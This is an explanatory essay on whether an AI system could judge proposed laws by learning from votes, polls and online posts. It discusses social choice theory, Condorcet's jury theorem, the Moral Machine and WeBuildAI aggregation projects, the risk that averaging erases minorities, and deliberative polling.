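# Whether an AI Can Learn Which Proposed Laws Are Good from Votes, Polls and Online Discussion

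## What it would mean for a machine to judge a law

An AI system that judges proposed laws takes the text of a bill and returns a verdict on whether the bill is good, or a score that ranks it against alternatives. To do this, it needs a standard for what makes a law good. One proposal is to learn that standard from people's votes, poll answers or online posts.

In most existing projects, officials or researchers pick the standard in advance. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had an AI tool for reviewing roughly 200,000 federal regulations. Political Wire's *DOGE Looks to Slash Regulations* (2025) quoted the tool's aim as finding those "no longer required by law", and Fox Business reported in *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* that it marked about 100,000 rules for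 possible elimination. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) describes a tool named SweetREX whose targets include rules that impose costs on private enterprises or limit business innovation. The United Arab Emirates wants a system that tracks the daily impact of laws on people and the economy and suggests changes, as Al Khawaldeh reported in *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws* (2025). *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) gave real bills from the Romanian Senate to commercial language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) and graded their reasoning by how closely it matched the official memoranda explaining each bill. A regulation could easily pass one of these tests and fail another, since a statute may still require a rule that costs businesses a great deal.

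### Approved of, beneficial, just

People call a law good in at least three senses. They may mean that people approve of it, as shown by votes, poll answers or statements. They may mean that it is beneficial, leaving those it affects better off, or that it is just, treating people as they have a right to be treated. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly distinguishes preferences, interests and values as things an AI system might follow. One reason he gives for separating interests from values is that punishing an innocent scapegoat might serve a society's collective interest by averting violence and still be wrong.

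The word "beneficial" also doesn't specify who benefits. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) asks a language model which of 34 kinds of actor a bill materially affects, and then whether the bill benefits or harms each one. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh the benefits and harms against each other.

The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 shows how differently a law can rate under different senses of "good". It banned labourers born in China from entering the United States and stopped Chinese residents from becoming citizens. Approval was nearly total among those who could vote. *It Didn't Start with Proposition 187* (Gendzel, 2009) reports that in an 1879 advisory referendum, Californians voted 154,638 to 883 in favour of excluding Chinese immigrants. The House of Representatives passed the Act by 202 votes to 37.

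Supporters of the Chinese Exclusion Act expected white workers to gain. *The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act on the Economic Development* (Long, Medici and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using records from eight western states between 1850 and 1940 to compare how counties with many Chinese residents in 1880 and counties with few developed before and after the Act. Long and colleagues estimate that the Act lowered the white male labour supply by 28 per cent and manufacturing output by 62 per cent. Because the West was growing fast, these figures represent lost growth rather than an absolute fall. The only white men who gained were miners born in the West. Another study, which followed individual US-born men through the census, found higher wages for low-skilled workers. Long and colleagues interpret the two results together as gains for some groups and losses for most. Many business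 owners had warned of such losses at the time, but they would have been a small minority in a count of votes.

As for justice, in 2012 the House adopted a resolution, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Regret for Passage of Laws Adversely Affecting the Chinese* (2012), which regretted laws that had harmed people of Chinese origin "because of their ethnicity". The reason behind the resolution, that the Act singled people out by ethnicity, was as true in 1882 as in 2012, and would have been true even if the Act had made the West richer. So although the resolution was itself a vote, by a later House with other opinions, it does not follow that "just" merely means "approved of by posterity".

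### Preferences and judgements

Suppose a town of 1,000 residents is considering a bill to close its centre to cars. 80 residents are strongly for the bill, 470 are mildly for it, 350 are mildly against it and 100 are strongly against it. True support is therefore 550 residents, or 55 per cent.

That figure does not distinguish between preferences, or what people want, and judgements, or what they think is right. A resident who drives to the bakery every morning may want the road open and still think that the town ought to close it. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2020) gives the similar example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would speed if it learned from her driving record, but would save energy if it learned from a questionnaire about how she thinks she should drive. Both methods are technically simple, and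 each arguably finds her real view.

Gabriel gives reasons not to take preferences at face value. People want things that harm them. They also have wishes about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people who have had few opportunities learn to want little, so their modest demands are poor evidence of what they deserve. Asking people for judgements instead of preferences removes some of these problems, but it would have done little for the Chinese in California, because supporters of exclusion presented it as the defence of a civilisation and may well have thought it right. Gabriel also argues more generally that what people do or believe cannot by itself settle what ought to be done, because people can be mistaken. This applies to judgements as well as preferences.

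### Votes, polls and posts

The three main kinds of data a machine might learn from differ in which people they include and what question those people answered.

A binding vote on the town's bill would count one vote from each eligible resident who turned out. The voters would decide whether the bill should become law, and they would have to live with the result. There is hardly any better evidence of approval for a single bill, but such votes are rare. On most ballots, people choose between candidates. As Gudiño-Rosero (2026) observes in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, candidates stand for bundles of proposals, so a vote for one of them does not show approval of every item. Legislators do vote on single texts, but they are few and speak for others. Courts can also overturn the result of a binding vote. In 1994, Gendzel recounts, 59 per cent of California's voters passed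 Proposition 187, which denied schooling and non-emergency medical care to immigrants without legal status. Courts soon nullified it, but a system that learned only from the ballot would have learned that the measure was good.

A poll of a random sample includes residents who would never have spoken up, except for those who refuse to answer. It is also subject to sampling error: a random sample of 100 from the town would put support within nine points of the true 55 per cent about nineteen times in twenty, so even a properly run poll of that size could easily show a majority against. The pollster chooses the question and its wording. Respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers do not directly change anything. Some will be thinking about the matter for the first time.

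Unsolicited online discussion comes from people who chose to post, as often as they liked, and some of them may live elsewhere. They weren't all answering the same question. One resident complains about parking, another replies to a neighbour, a third jokes about the mayor, and a model has to infer from their words who supports the bill. Online discussion is attractive because there is so much of it. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) recommends using language models to find citizens' views in more text than a team could read, including social media. But online discussion is subject to self-selection, the bias that arises when people decide for themselves whether to be in the data. The balance of posts may therefore differ greatly from public opinion, which is the distribution of views in the whole population, including people who don't post.

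Some data share features of both polls and online discussion. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers showed volunteers random pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes, and asked which they preferred. Gudiño-Rosero later trained models on the answers. Everyone was asked the same precise question, as in a poll, but participants chose to take part, as people do online.

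### Whose views, measured how, combined how

Baum argues that building any system to follow society's views requires three choices: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one (aggregation).

In the town, counting only the 1,000 residents already decides who has standing. It leaves out the commuters who park there, the van drivers who supply the shops, and people who will move in ten years from now. The exclusion was starker in California, where the electorate of 1879 was all white. The Act then barred Chinese residents from citizenship, and so from ever voting on its renewal. Congress renewed it in 1892, made it permanent in 1904 and repealed it only in 1943. A machine judging the Act from voter data in those decades would have relied on data that the Act itself had shaped.

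Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured a single value, how much people discount future gains and losses against present ones. The estimated yearly rates ran from minus 6 per cent, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Some of the spread comes from what people were discounting, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the method. A machine's verdict on a bill with costs now and benefits in thirty years would therefore depend on which study's rate it used.

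How views are combined can reverse a result even when nobody disputes the data. If each resident counts once, the town's bill passes by 550 to 450. If a strong view counts six times as much as a mild one, the sides tie at 950 each, and with any greater weight the bill fails. With three or more options, reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. A cruder failure is to count contributions instead of people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and what Baum calls a "vocal minority" taught it to speak obscenities.

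These methods combine the views of different people. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish this social aggregation from moral aggregation, which combines values. Even a resident deciding alone has to weigh cleaner air against the shops' revenue.

Seth Baum argues that a machine that tried to make the three choices itself, perhaps by asking people how they would like to be counted, would first need a rule for whom to ask. For example, women in the United States got the vote because men voted to give it to them. He concludes that builders who turn to public opinion to avoid making ethical decisions will not succeed. That seems right, but they still differ from builders who simply write down the standard, since Baum grants that learning from society can reduce how far designers impose their own views. For a town bill, electoral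 law already sets who can vote and counts each vote once. A builder who copies those rules at least uses ones that residents already live under, though the referendum of 1879 shows that such rules may be bad.

### Learning from comparisons

People find it much easier to say which of two laws they prefer than to score one out of a hundred, so a common training method starts from comparisons. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that AI companies use for chatbots. People see two outputs and pick one. The developers then train a reward model on these comparisons to give each option a single score. In the usual formula, if two options have scores a and b, the chance that a person picks the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give each option an even chance, and a one-point lead gives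 the higher-scored option a chance of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

If all 1,000 residents compared "close the centre" with "leave it open", and 55 per cent picked closing, its fitted score would be about 0.2 higher. A company building a chatbot then trains the language model to write outputs that score well, but for a bill the score itself could serve as the verdict. The model usually computes the score from the text, so it can also score a bill that nobody has compared with anything. This matters because people can't be expected to compare every pair, and the 67 Brazilian proposals alone make 2,211. But the method assumes, as Conitzer and colleagues spell out, that there is one true set of scores and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. The lead of 0.2 would be the same whether every resident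 were wavering or 450 of them objected on principle.

### Four views and five questions

Some hold that a good law is one that people approve of in a fair count, so the machine's task is to sample and count opinions. Others would count only considered judgements, the views people hold after getting relevant information and hearing other sides. Others would judge a law by its effects or its fit with existing law rather than by opinion. Some think no machine should give the verdict. In their view, a law needs legitimacy, meaning that the people bound by it have reason to accept it, and accurate prediction does not provide that.

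People in this last group could accept favourable answers to every factual question and still object. For the others, much depends on five questions. What do language models already say when someone asks whether a policy is good? Does online discussion reflect public opinion? Can a model predict the opinions of people nobody has asked? Can anyone stop organised groups from manipulating the input once they know it affects the verdict? And what happens to the views of the 450 residents who opposed the bill when a single score has to represent the whole town?

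## The view that a good law is one people approve of when fairly counted

There are two reasons to think that a good law is one people approve of. The first is that approval makes a law good, because the people who must obey it have equal authority over it and nobody has the higher authority to say they chose wrongly. The second is that approval is evidence that a law is good. On this view, a law is good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but a large group is more likely to judge it correctly than a small one. An AI would count votes the same way in either case. But when a majority backs a terrible law, an AI that counts perfectly can still be wrong if approval is only evidence, whereas on the first view it can err only by miscounting.

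### Equal authority

Suppose the town's mayor is certain that the centre should be closed to cars, and closes it against the wishes of most residents. She may be right, but the residents disagree in good faith, all of them have to live under the same rule, and she has treated her judgement as worth more than theirs. A vote in which each person counts once avoids this. The losers can still think the result is mistaken, but they have a reason to go along with it because nobody has ranked their judgement below anyone else's. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, uses the term "authority gaps" for cases in which a state enforces a law that its subjects have no moral duty to obey. If a law's democratic origin can create such a duty, democracies may have fewer of these gaps.

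For a choice between two options there is a mathematical argument for simple majority rule. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's views into one collective ranking or decision. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only one that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A rule that required 60 per cent approval for the town's bill would fail the test, since it favours leaving things as they are. (With three or more options, Arrow's theorem rules out any equally clean answer.)

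California's 1879 referendum on Chinese exclusion gave no vote to the Chinese residents whom it would affect most, so someone who believes in equal authority can reject the result as not fairly counted, on grounds of equality alone. Who can vote also affects what governments do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of African Americans, who secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965.

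Yet Chinese votes would not have changed the result in California, because exclusion won by more than 153,000 votes and far fewer Chinese people than that lived in the state. To condemn the law, someone who believes in equal authority has to add that a majority loses its authority when it uses its votes to deny other people equal standing. Accounts of this kind usually set limits on a majority's authority. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten 2011) discusses one of the fullest, Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality*, along with the considerations that weaken or undermine a democracy's claim to obedience. A machine built on this view would have to screen out such laws before counting anything, using some standard other than the count.

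### Many voters as evidence

The case for treating approval as evidence starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability p of picking the correct one. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty if p is above one half and falls if p is below one half.

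The effect is strong even when voters are barely better than a coin. Among 1,001 voters, the majority is right when at least 501 of them are. If each voter is independently right with probability p, the chance of this is the sum of C(1001, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1001 − k) over every k from 501 to 1,001, where C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 1,001. For p = 0.52 this is about 90 per cent. On average 520 or 521 voters are right, and the number typically varies by about 16 either way, so it falls to 500 or fewer only about one time in ten. For p = 0.48 the majority is right about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a single voter picked at random.

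*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of the original theorem. All voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, nobody is swayed by other voters or outside factors, and everyone picks one of exactly two options. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that there must also be an objectively correct option. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) adds that the voters must share the aim of reaching the correct decision. A resident who votes to keep the road open for his own drive to the bakery is expressing a preference rather than a judgement, so his vote is weak evidence of what would be good for the town.

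The theorem also can't show whether people are more likely to be right than wrong. If Californian voters in 1879 had been independent, their near-unanimous vote for exclusion would have been overwhelming evidence for it if each voter was slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and overwhelming evidence against it if each was slightly more likely to be wrong.

### What happens when voters share their information

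People's votes are not independent when they get their information from the same sources. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists shared information sources, deliberation and strategic voting as causes of correlated votes.

Suppose 1,001 people all read the same report on traffic before they vote. Such reports are sound 70 per cent of the time, and each reader then has a 55 per cent chance of voting correctly. Otherwise the report misleads, and the chance drops to 45 per cent. Each reader is still right 52 per cent of the time on average, as before. But the majority is now almost certain to be right when the report is sound and wrong when it misleads, so it is right about 70 per cent of the time instead of 90. A million readers would do no better, because they would all have read the same report.

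Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension, and the traffic report is an example. If we hold the report's quality fixed, the readers' votes are independent again, but the readers are no longer competent if the report is misleading.

Epistemic democrats, who defend democracy because it tends to reach correct decisions, have several replies. The most modest is to give up the claim that huge groups are infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann hold that this claim follows only from unjustified premises, whereas the claim that larger groups are more reliable does not depend on them. The example fits the second claim, since one reader is right 52 per cent of the time, 101 readers about 64 per cent, and 1,001 readers about 70 per cent.

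Another reply is that weak correlation does limited harm. *More, better or different?* (2024) shows that the average strength of the correlations sets a bound on the harm. How reassuring this is depends on how competent the voters are. In the traffic example, the correlation between any two votes is below 0.01, yet it lowers the majority's accuracy by 20 percentage points because the readers were barely better than chance. If readers were instead right 63 per cent of the time after a sound report and 53 per cent after a misleading one, the majority would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

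Dependence between votes can even help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts Ladha's 1992 result that groups that tend to make different mistakes offset each other, so the majority can do better even when some voters are poorly informed. Anyone collecting data on bills therefore has a reason to look for people who get their news from different places, not merely for more people.

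*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* concludes that, before one knows anything about the voters, the theorem's favorable outcome is highly unlikely unless more rational voters' votes count for more. Everyone would keep a weight of at least one. This weighting might produce better evidence, but someone who believes in equal authority couldn't accept it, so the two reasons for counting approval support different AI designs.

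### The Moral Machine voting system

A well-known attempt to build such a machine concerns car accidents instead of laws. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that nobody has a formal statement of the correct ethical principles. It proposes a four-step method for automating ethical decisions anyway, by aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas.

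The first step is to collect comparisons. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each of 13 dilemmas, the visitor chooses between two outcomes, each of which kills one group and spares the other. The dataset holds 18,254,285 such choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Each outcome is represented by 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types (such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs), and the total number of victims.

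Next, the researchers fit a model of each voter, which scores an outcome by multiplying each of its 23 features by a weight and adding up the results. The model adds random noise to allow for inconsistent answers, so an outcome with a one-point lead wins about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fit the weights as they would for a reward model, but to one person's recorded choices at a time. Each model can then predict that person's choice between outcomes he or she never saw.

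The third step is to summarise the models. A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million of them, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the models' weights into a single set in advance.

Finally, when a new dilemma comes up, the system in principle holds a vote among the models. In practice, it scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under the averaged model this outcome wins, or ties for first place, by any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so nobody has to choose among them. But the proof in effect assumes an electorate of noisy copies of one average person. If the 1.3 million separate models voted instead, different rules could still pick different winners.

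The researchers measured what the averaging loses by comparing its choices with the results, estimated by sampling, of a vote among the separate models. The winner of the vote was the option with the highest Borda score, which is the share of people who prefer an option to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. Across 3,000 test cases, the two methods agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten.

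These figures show that the average is a good substitute for the individual models. The researchers could not check in the same way how well those models represent the people, since nobody knows how 1.3 million people would vote on a new dilemma, but they tested the learning step on simulated voters whose preferences they knew. With 20 voters, 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models elected the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6 per cent. The Moral Machine has more than 20 features and fewer than 15 comparisons per person, so its individual models are probably rough.

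Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this error to cancel out across voters, and in the simulation with 10 features, doubling the number of voters raised the figure from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent. They also quote the hope, from an earlier paper, that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". This is the reasoning of the jury theorem and has the same weakness, since mistakes that many visitors share, such as a common prejudice, stay in the average.

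To judge bills this way, somebody would have to describe each bill as a list of features. For the town's bill, these might include cleaner air, the shops' revenue and access for disabled residents. The machine could learn how much people care about a feature only if it was listed. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the choice of features is contentious, and ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives. They also suggest adding ethical or legal principles over time and using the vote only where the principles give no answer. Someone who believes in equal authority needs principles like these to exclude laws such as the Chinese Exclusion Act.

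### WeBuildAI

Visitors to the Moral Machine had nothing at stake in their answers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a similar method with people who knew the decision well and would be affected by it. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, carry donated food to organisations such as food pantries. For each donation, somebody has to pick one recipient out of hundreds. A nearby pantry saves the volunteer time, but a distant one may serve a poorer area.

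The voters were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's own staff. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reports that Lee and colleagues learned a model for each of 18 people, using eight features:

- travel time
- the size of the recipient organisation
- access to food in its neighbourhood
- median household income there
- the poverty rate there
- weeks since its last donation
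- the number of donations it received in the past three months
- whether the donated food is of a common type

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes a method in which each person's model ranks the possible recipients and the Borda rule combines the rankings into one, without averaging the models first.

The individual models were much better than the Moral Machine's could have been. Many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, report that the models predicted choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also report that procedures became fairer and food was better distributed, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in earlier decisions by the organisation's staff.

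So the method can work where a few well-informed people face many similar decisions. Bills are harder because they vary more. Eight features may be enough to describe a food delivery, but it is difficult to think of eight that would cover both a car ban and a change to inheritance tax. Somebody also had to decide how many of the 18 would be donors and how many recipients, and that decision did much to determine whose views counted.

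### How averaging can erase a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging people's weights can leave a minority with almost nothing. They imagine two unanimous groups and picture each group's weights as an arrow. The arrows point the same way if the groups care about the same things in the same proportions, and in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart, if one group wants exactly what the other wants to avoid. Only the direction of the averaged arrow matters, because its length doesn't affect which option scores highest.

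If the options are spread evenly in all directions, the share of cases in which two arrows disagree is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. It follows that the minority wins a share of the disputes equal to

(angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's) / (angle between the minority's arrow and the majority's).

For a minority of 30 per cent, with arrows of equal length, the formula gives these results:

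| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 per cent share, and it does worst when it disagrees most. In the last row, adding seven parts of an arrow pointing north to three parts of one pointing south leaves four parts pointing north, which is exactly the majority's direction.

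Strategic reporting makes this worse, because a group might exaggerate its weights to pull the average its way. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that brings the average back to its own true weights. So in any stable outcome, where neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30 per cent minority, a stable outcome exists only if the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart. Taking the median of each weight removes the reward for lying in this two-group case, but it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Letting one randomly chosen person decide would be proportional and give no one a reason to lie, but few people would want to make law that way.

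Defenders of counting can first reply that averaging treats the minority better than majority voting does. If the same two groups voted on each dispute, the minority would lose 70 to 30 every time, while an average of honest reports gives it at least something. The objection therefore applies more strongly to majority voting repeated over many bills. A believer in equal authority may answer that losing a fair vote is no injustice. That is persuasive for a single bill, or when the losers on one bill are among the winners on the next, but much less so for a group that loses every time.

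A second defence is to combine the weights differently. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ordinary average with an "angular mean", the arrow with the smallest total of squared angles to the voters' arrows. With a 30 per cent minority, this arrow lies 30 per cent of the way from the majority's to the minority's, so the minority wins 30 per cent of the disputes however far apart the groups are. Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, each group agrees with the machine on at least its proportional share of rankings in the long run. The proof still assumes that options are spread evenly, and it also assumes that people's stated weights are their real ones.

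Real disagreement may also be milder than in the worst rows of the table. Baharav and colleagues compared five aggregation rules on data from the Moral Machine, a study of kidney allocation and 412 Food Rescue. People's arrows were on average 21, 57 and 62 degrees apart, respectively, and all five rules did about equally well. But their Moral Machine data consisted of 137 sets of weights rather than 1.3 million individual ones, so they may understate how much individuals differ. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) looked only at Moral Machine cases with high disagreement and found signs that the combined model leaned towards majority opinion.

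When Baharav and colleagues cut the data down to the two features that divided people most, the rules gave different results. In the kidney data, the ordinary average gave the worst-placed of 404 people only 0.3 times a proportional share, while the angular mean gave 3.3 times. But a proportional share for one person is only one ranking in 404, so even under the angular mean the worst-placed person agreed with the machine less than 1 per cent of the time. Proportionality also counts every dispute equally, so a minority could win 30 per cent of disputes, all about parking, and lose the one about whether its members may stay in the country.

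### An agent for every citizen

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed keeping people's models separate and letting each person own one. Under his proposal, which he calls augmented democracy, every citizen has a software agent that learns their views and uses them to vote on bills. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), which Hidalgo wrote with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi, describes such agents as personalised "digital twins" that act as intermediaries or assistants for each voter. A resident might tell her agent about herself and compare some pairs of proposals. When the car bill came up, the agent would work out how she would probably vote and either advise her or vote for her. The total of the agents' votes would decide the verdict on the bill.

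The aim is to let people judge each of a candidate's policies separately without having to study every bill. An agent would do the reading, so a resident could support a party's car ban and oppose its tax plan. Gudiño-Rosero places the idea between representative and direct democracy. Its proponents, quoted in *One Person, One Bot* (2025), describe a collection of agents, "each controlled by its own human", rather than a single AI politician that listens to everyone. An early test used models trained on little more than the Brazilian volunteers' demographic details and choices.

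Giving each citizen one agent that they can correct fits the belief in equal authority better than an averaged model does. The minority in Feffer and colleagues' example would still lose every dispute, because the agents just vote. It is also unclear whether an agent's vote counts as its owner's approval if the owner never looked at the bill.

The agents fit less well with the idea that approval is evidence. If millions of them run on the same few language models, an error in one model will push many votes in the same direction, much as the traffic report did, and adding more citizens would not correct the error.

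## The view that only considered judgement should count

The Moral Machine's averaged model and Hidalgo's software agents start from people's answers as given. Many philosophers and political scientists think this is a mistake, because some of those answers come from malice, low expectations or factual error. On this view, a machine should learn only from informed, considered judgements.

### Malice, resignation and error

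In January 1971 the US Congress restricted food stamps to households whose members were all related. Jacinta Moreno, a 56-year-old diabetic, lived with Ermina Sanchez and Sanchez's three children and shared their expenses. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, she was poor enough to qualify, but the new rule excluded her. The few remarks legislators left on record suggested they wanted to exclude "hippies" and "hippie communes". In 1973 the Court struck the rule down, holding that "a bare congressional desire to harm a politically unpopular group" is not a legitimate reason for a law. An AI that learned from the votes in Congress would have missed this motive, because a vote cast to spite hippies is recorded the same way as one cast to save money.

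People also stop wanting what they think they cannot have. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference in *Sour grapes*, whose title comes from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. A poll of women in her position might have found little demand for an equal-pay law.

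It is often hard to tell whether a preference is adaptive. In 1889 Ward's *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage* asked the men and women of England to oppose giving women the vote in parliamentary elections. From 1908 she led a women's league against suffrage, according to UK Parliament's *Anti-suffragists*. Ward was a successful novelist, and she may have reached her view by thinking about it. Others who agreed with her may have come to accept an exclusion they could not change. Elster offers a partial test: if a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. Women who did not want to vote in 1889 were not free to vote, so the test cannot determine whether their preference was adaptive.

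Factual mistakes are easier to demonstrate. KFF (2025), a US health policy organisation, asked 1,322 adults in February 2025 what share of the federal budget went to foreign aid. The average guess was 26 per cent, while the true figure is about 1 per cent. At first 58 per cent said the country was spending too much on aid, but this fell to 34 per cent after they heard the true figure. The share fell by 31 percentage points among Republicans, 26 among independents and 14 among Democrats.

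An error of this size can change what an answer means. *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026) reports a 2026 poll in which about seven in ten Americans supported setting foreign aid at 2 per cent of the budget. That would double the earlier level, but respondents had to guess what that level was, and many probably thought they were supporting a cut. An AI that learned from these answers would have recorded broad approval for doubling foreign aid.

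When the pollsters then revealed the true level, 41 per cent called it about right and 37 per cent too low. IGC (2026), an institute at Florida State University, found that many people revised their views after learning the figure, but that substantial disagreement remained, especially between political groups.

### Who does the filtering

An AI could discard the votes for the food stamp rule only if it had a standard that counts spite towards hippies as a bad reason for a law. It would then already be judging laws by something other than people's views, and it is unclear why it would need those views at all.

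The economist John Harsanyi answers that most of the filtering can use the person's own standard. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he distinguishes manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, correcting someone's guess about the aid budget imposes nothing on him, because he would have wanted to be right about it.

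But a well-informed, calm person can still be malicious. Harsanyi therefore also excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even where they are a person's true preferences. He argues that our duty to consider other people's wishes comes from goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. This is a moral argument, and someone who rejects its premise has no reason to accept the exclusion. Harsanyi concedes that nobody has a satisfactory general theory of which interests are legitimate.

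Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to the other part of the filter. Harsanyi measures how strongly people want things by the risks they will take to get them, but he excludes choices they make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath considers this inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. In one of Harsanyi's own examples, a person risks his life escaping a despotic government to get a university education, and Harsanyi concludes that he values education very highly. An official who disliked the escape could as easily call it rash and give it no weight.

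Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, looks to people's own preferences for reasons to filter some of them out. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt usually has plans that depend on his staying healthy, so a lawmaker can appeal to those plans to justify ignoring his refusal. People may also wish they did not have a certain desire, or agree to stop meddling in their neighbours' lives if the neighbours do the same. Goodin even argues that humiliating a man satisfies a sadist more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's dignity, so the sadist's own preference implies that public policy should respect dignity. But a sadist could consistently want society to respect people in general and make an exception for his victims.

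Goodin also distinguishes between filtering what goes into a decision and filtering what comes out. Constitutional rights mostly filter the output by forbidding certain results, whatever people want. He prefers to filter the input, because a state that weighs a wish to degrade someone has already shown that person disrespect, even if it decides against that wish. For a machine that learns from votes, however, an output filter is much easier to build. Its designers could check each bill against a list of rights. They could filter the input only if they knew why people voted as they did, which ballots don't record.

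Goodin responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that ignoring a person's vote is milder than forcing him to do something, and that voters can remove officials who override them and turn out to be wrong. That safeguard would apply to a machine only if voters could remove the people who run it.

Elster and Nussbaum are more willing to accept that the filter involves judgement. Elster says he has no criterion for when a want is autonomous, but he tentatively proposes a condition that autonomous wants should meet. When the available options change, a person who preferred one option to another may become indifferent between them, but should not reverse the preference. The fox may lose interest in grapes, but if he preferred raspberries to strawberries, he should not start preferring strawberries. Researchers could check this by asking the same people to rank the same policies before and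 after a reform, although preferences that passed might still come from habit or pressure.

Nussbaum starts from a list of central human capabilities, such as bodily integrity, which she defends with arguments that do not depend on what people currently want. To the charge that this is undemocratic, she answers that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's desire even for basic liberties, so a government that refuses to question existing preferences may serve democracy badly. She softens the imposition by requiring only that people be able to do certain things, so women would have the right to vote but no duty to. She also softens it by giving some weight to what people say after a change. In a village in Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without reliable clean water had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme, they protested for water and electricity,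 and they would not have gone back.

Asking people afterwards is probably the best check available, because it leaves the final judgement to the people concerned. But it is imperfect, because a programme that changes what people want may also change how they judge the programme. The village women might also have wanted clean water all along without knowing that they could get it.

Correcting facts is easier to defend than removing malice, but it also requires choices. KFF told people that "only" about 1 per cent of the budget went to aid. It could truthfully have given the sum in dollars instead, and might have got different answers. So there seems to be no neutral filter. Goodin's most practical suggestion is to let people filter their own preferences by deciding together in public. He cites anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand, where people often voted on public works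 differently from how they had said they would. During the discussions, they gave more and more weight to the good of the community. Goodin admits that some perverse preferences, such as "principled malevolence", would remain, and he leaves policy-makers to filter those out.

### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. Organisers poll a random sample of the population, then send the participants a briefing that advisers with opposing views have checked for balance. Over a weekend or so, participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end, they answer the original poll questions again.

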